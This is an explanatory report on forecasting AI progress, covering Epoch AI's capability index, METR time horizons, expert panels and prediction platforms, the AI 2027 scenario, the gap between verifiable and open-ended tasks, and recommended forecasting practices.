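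Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A computer estimates all of them together from a table of scores. Suppose that an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1, and that two models score 50% and 88% on the old test. The second model is then two units more able than the first. If the second model scores 12% on the new test, that test is four units harder than the old one. Without running the first model on the new test, we can predict that it should score about 2%.

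Epoch AI's index has no maximum, and it covers a longer period than most of the tests it includes. Its weakness is that its unit has no meaning outside the formula. METR links ability to human working time, but Epoch AI gave up that link to combine many kinds of test. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Without equal steps, a straight line or a bend on the chart may not reflect the true pace of progress. The index is still useful for ranking models and for predicting scores on tests similar to those it includes.

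The growth rate of the index has not been stable either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have predicted only about half of the later gain. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with research, but outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

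Epoch AI also looked for a speed-up across the industry. It found one on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, for which it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. AI companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

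A fair hindcast of the index would require recalculating it for each past date using only the scores that existed then, because the ability now listed for a 2023 model depends partly on benchmarks that appeared later.

### Expert panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, the panel that Todd joined in August 2025. It regularly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The respondents to surveys such as Grace's changed from one year to the next, so a shift in the median did not show whether anyone had changed their mind. A panel can follow each person's forecasts and compare them with the outcomes.

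LEAP's record so far is short and, on benchmarks, poor. Most members forecast even lower FrontierMath scores than Todd, whose own forecast was about three years too late. Asking the same people again can reveal such errors sooner, but it does not give them a better measure to extrapolate. If most members underestimate a new training method, their median will be too low however large the panel is. The results of the 2022 tournament suggest that even a few years of good forecasting scores would be little evidence that the panel's forecasts for 2050 are accurate.

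Prediction platforms such as Metaculus take forecasts from anyone who registers and publish a combined forecast that changes as people revise their answers. This helps when there is sudden news, such as o3's mathematics score, which came out during AI Digest's survey.

It also makes a platform's accuracy depend on when someone scores it. A forecast made the day before a question closes will usually be accurate, while one made a year earlier may not be, so a fair comparison has to use forecasts made equally far ahead. Metaculus has a mixed record on benchmarks. Its forecasts for June 2023 were good, but those in its AI progress tournament were too low.

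Forecasting platforms need questions that a judge can settle, so they favor questions about benchmark scores and product releases over questions about broader effects. Even a precise rule for settling a question may miss what people wanted to know. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive attract the most attention, but nobody can score them yet.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress in far more detail than a survey could. It predicts that AI systems' time horizon will grow faster than exponentially and that AI systems will then speed up AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has called METR's time-horizon measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

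When growth is faster than exponential, the forecast date is very sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months, after which the projected horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 10% less time, this happens after 40 months, and if every doubling takes four months, it never happens.

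Forecasters can hardly distinguish these possibilities using early data. After one year, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 13, 11 or 8, depending on the curve. The largest of these factors is less than twice the smallest, while the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 (12 hours) is more than four times the bottom (2.8 hours).

The scenario's early numbers were somewhat too high. Commenters in the thread started by tdo noted that it predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, while the actual score was about 75%. It also predicted that by the end of that year, AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the usual ratio of one to five held, the figure for Opus 4.5 would have been about one hour. The prediction would then have been two doublings too high, or six to nine months early at the recent pace METR estimated in January. Lifland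 and Kokotajlo estimated, after revision, that overall progress in 2025 was about 75% of the predicted pace.

Judgments about 2026 disagree much more. Mowshowitz reads METR's report on Anthropic as showing that AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead compares the scenario with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's horizons at 80% success were 111 and 114 times as long as those in the companies' data. A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, or about two years of growth at the current rate.

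The scenario's main advantage is that it gives specific numbers, so graders can find out where it went wrong. But so far they have mostly graded the part that extended existing trends. Those grades provide little evidence about the later part, where AI research speeds itself up, and most of the scenario's dramatic conclusions depend on that part.

### Progress on open-ended work

Naam's comparison is part of a wider dispute over what a rising index shows. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. If they are right, forecasters could predict the time horizon accurately and still greatly overestimate what AI will do in a research laboratory or an office.

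Their main evidence is an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

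The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also left more than half of their budget unspent. A different model, run on one of the questions with different software, made nearly all the same mistakes.

Other tests found that models had trouble with judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

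These results show a gap, but testing whether it is growing requires at least two measurements over time. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks but were improving on them at a similar rate to less messy ones. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished work, the best score rose as fast in log-odds as FrontierMath scores had. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. A person had to step in once, when the agent could not locate some credentials it had stored.

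OpenAI's records of its own research allow a more direct check. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. That is a rise of 0.15 a month in log-odds. If β is 0.6 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's curve implies a rise of 0.17 a month on tasks of a fixed length. By this measure, AI improved about as fast at OpenAI's everyday research as on METR's tasks. However, staff may have given the agents different kinds of task in October than in March. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

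The difference in level is much clearer, but part of it may come from whose working time is measured. Naam calculates that horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR bases its task times on people new to the task. When it tested people on problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI bases its times on its own researchers, a large part of the 33-fold gap could exist even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work. Naam also estimated METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds further uncertainty.

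Kapoor and colleagues plan to run the same open-ended tests on successive models, which would show whether the gap is growing. Until they have results from several generations of models, there is good evidence that the gap is large but only weak evidence that it is growing.

### Practices that the evidence favors

Forecasters should test their error ranges on past data before publishing them. Farmer and Lafond's basic formula gave ranges that were too narrow even for technologies with decades of data. AI measures have shorter records, and their growth rate is uncertain. METR's three doubling times in January 2026 gave forecasts from 19 to about 90 hours, so a range based on only one of them would have been too narrow. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours contained the November figure partly because she had allowed for uncertainty about which rate would continue. The test should use the figures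 available at the time, because later revisions can be large. METR, for example, later cut one estimate for GPT-4 by more than half.

A forecast should also state its most uncertain step separately. Suppose someone wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks (167 hours of work) half the time. Starting from a 27-hour horizon and doubling every 3.6 months gives September 2027 for tasks like METR's. If real research requires a horizon 33 times as long, the date moves to about March 2029. The 18-month difference comes entirely from converting test results to workplace performance, and better data on the growth rate would not reduce it. Cotra's 2020 model had the same problem with the compute required for transformative AI. If a forecast gives both dates and explains why they differ, readers can substitute their own conversion.

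Forecasters need to update their starting figures often. Updating the starting horizon and growth rate between March and August 2025 reduced the hindcast's error from seven months to one. Out-of-date starting prices also made many of the chip price forecasts in the 2022 tournament inaccurate. But forecasters should give a new figure less weight when its interval is wide, as it was for Opus 4.6. When researchers replace a set of tasks, running several older models on the new set makes updates more reliable, because it shows how much of an apparent change comes from the tasks. METR did this in January 2026.

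Forecasters should record the size and direction of every error. Todd forecast better after noticing that their earlier forecasts had been consistently too low and working out why. The graders of *AI 2027* summarized its errors as a single ratio, which anyone can use to adjust the scenario's later dates and then check them against events. Forecasters should also keep separate records for each kind of quantity, because opposite errors can cancel out, as they did when Prieto pooled the Metaculus forecasts of benchmarks and compute.
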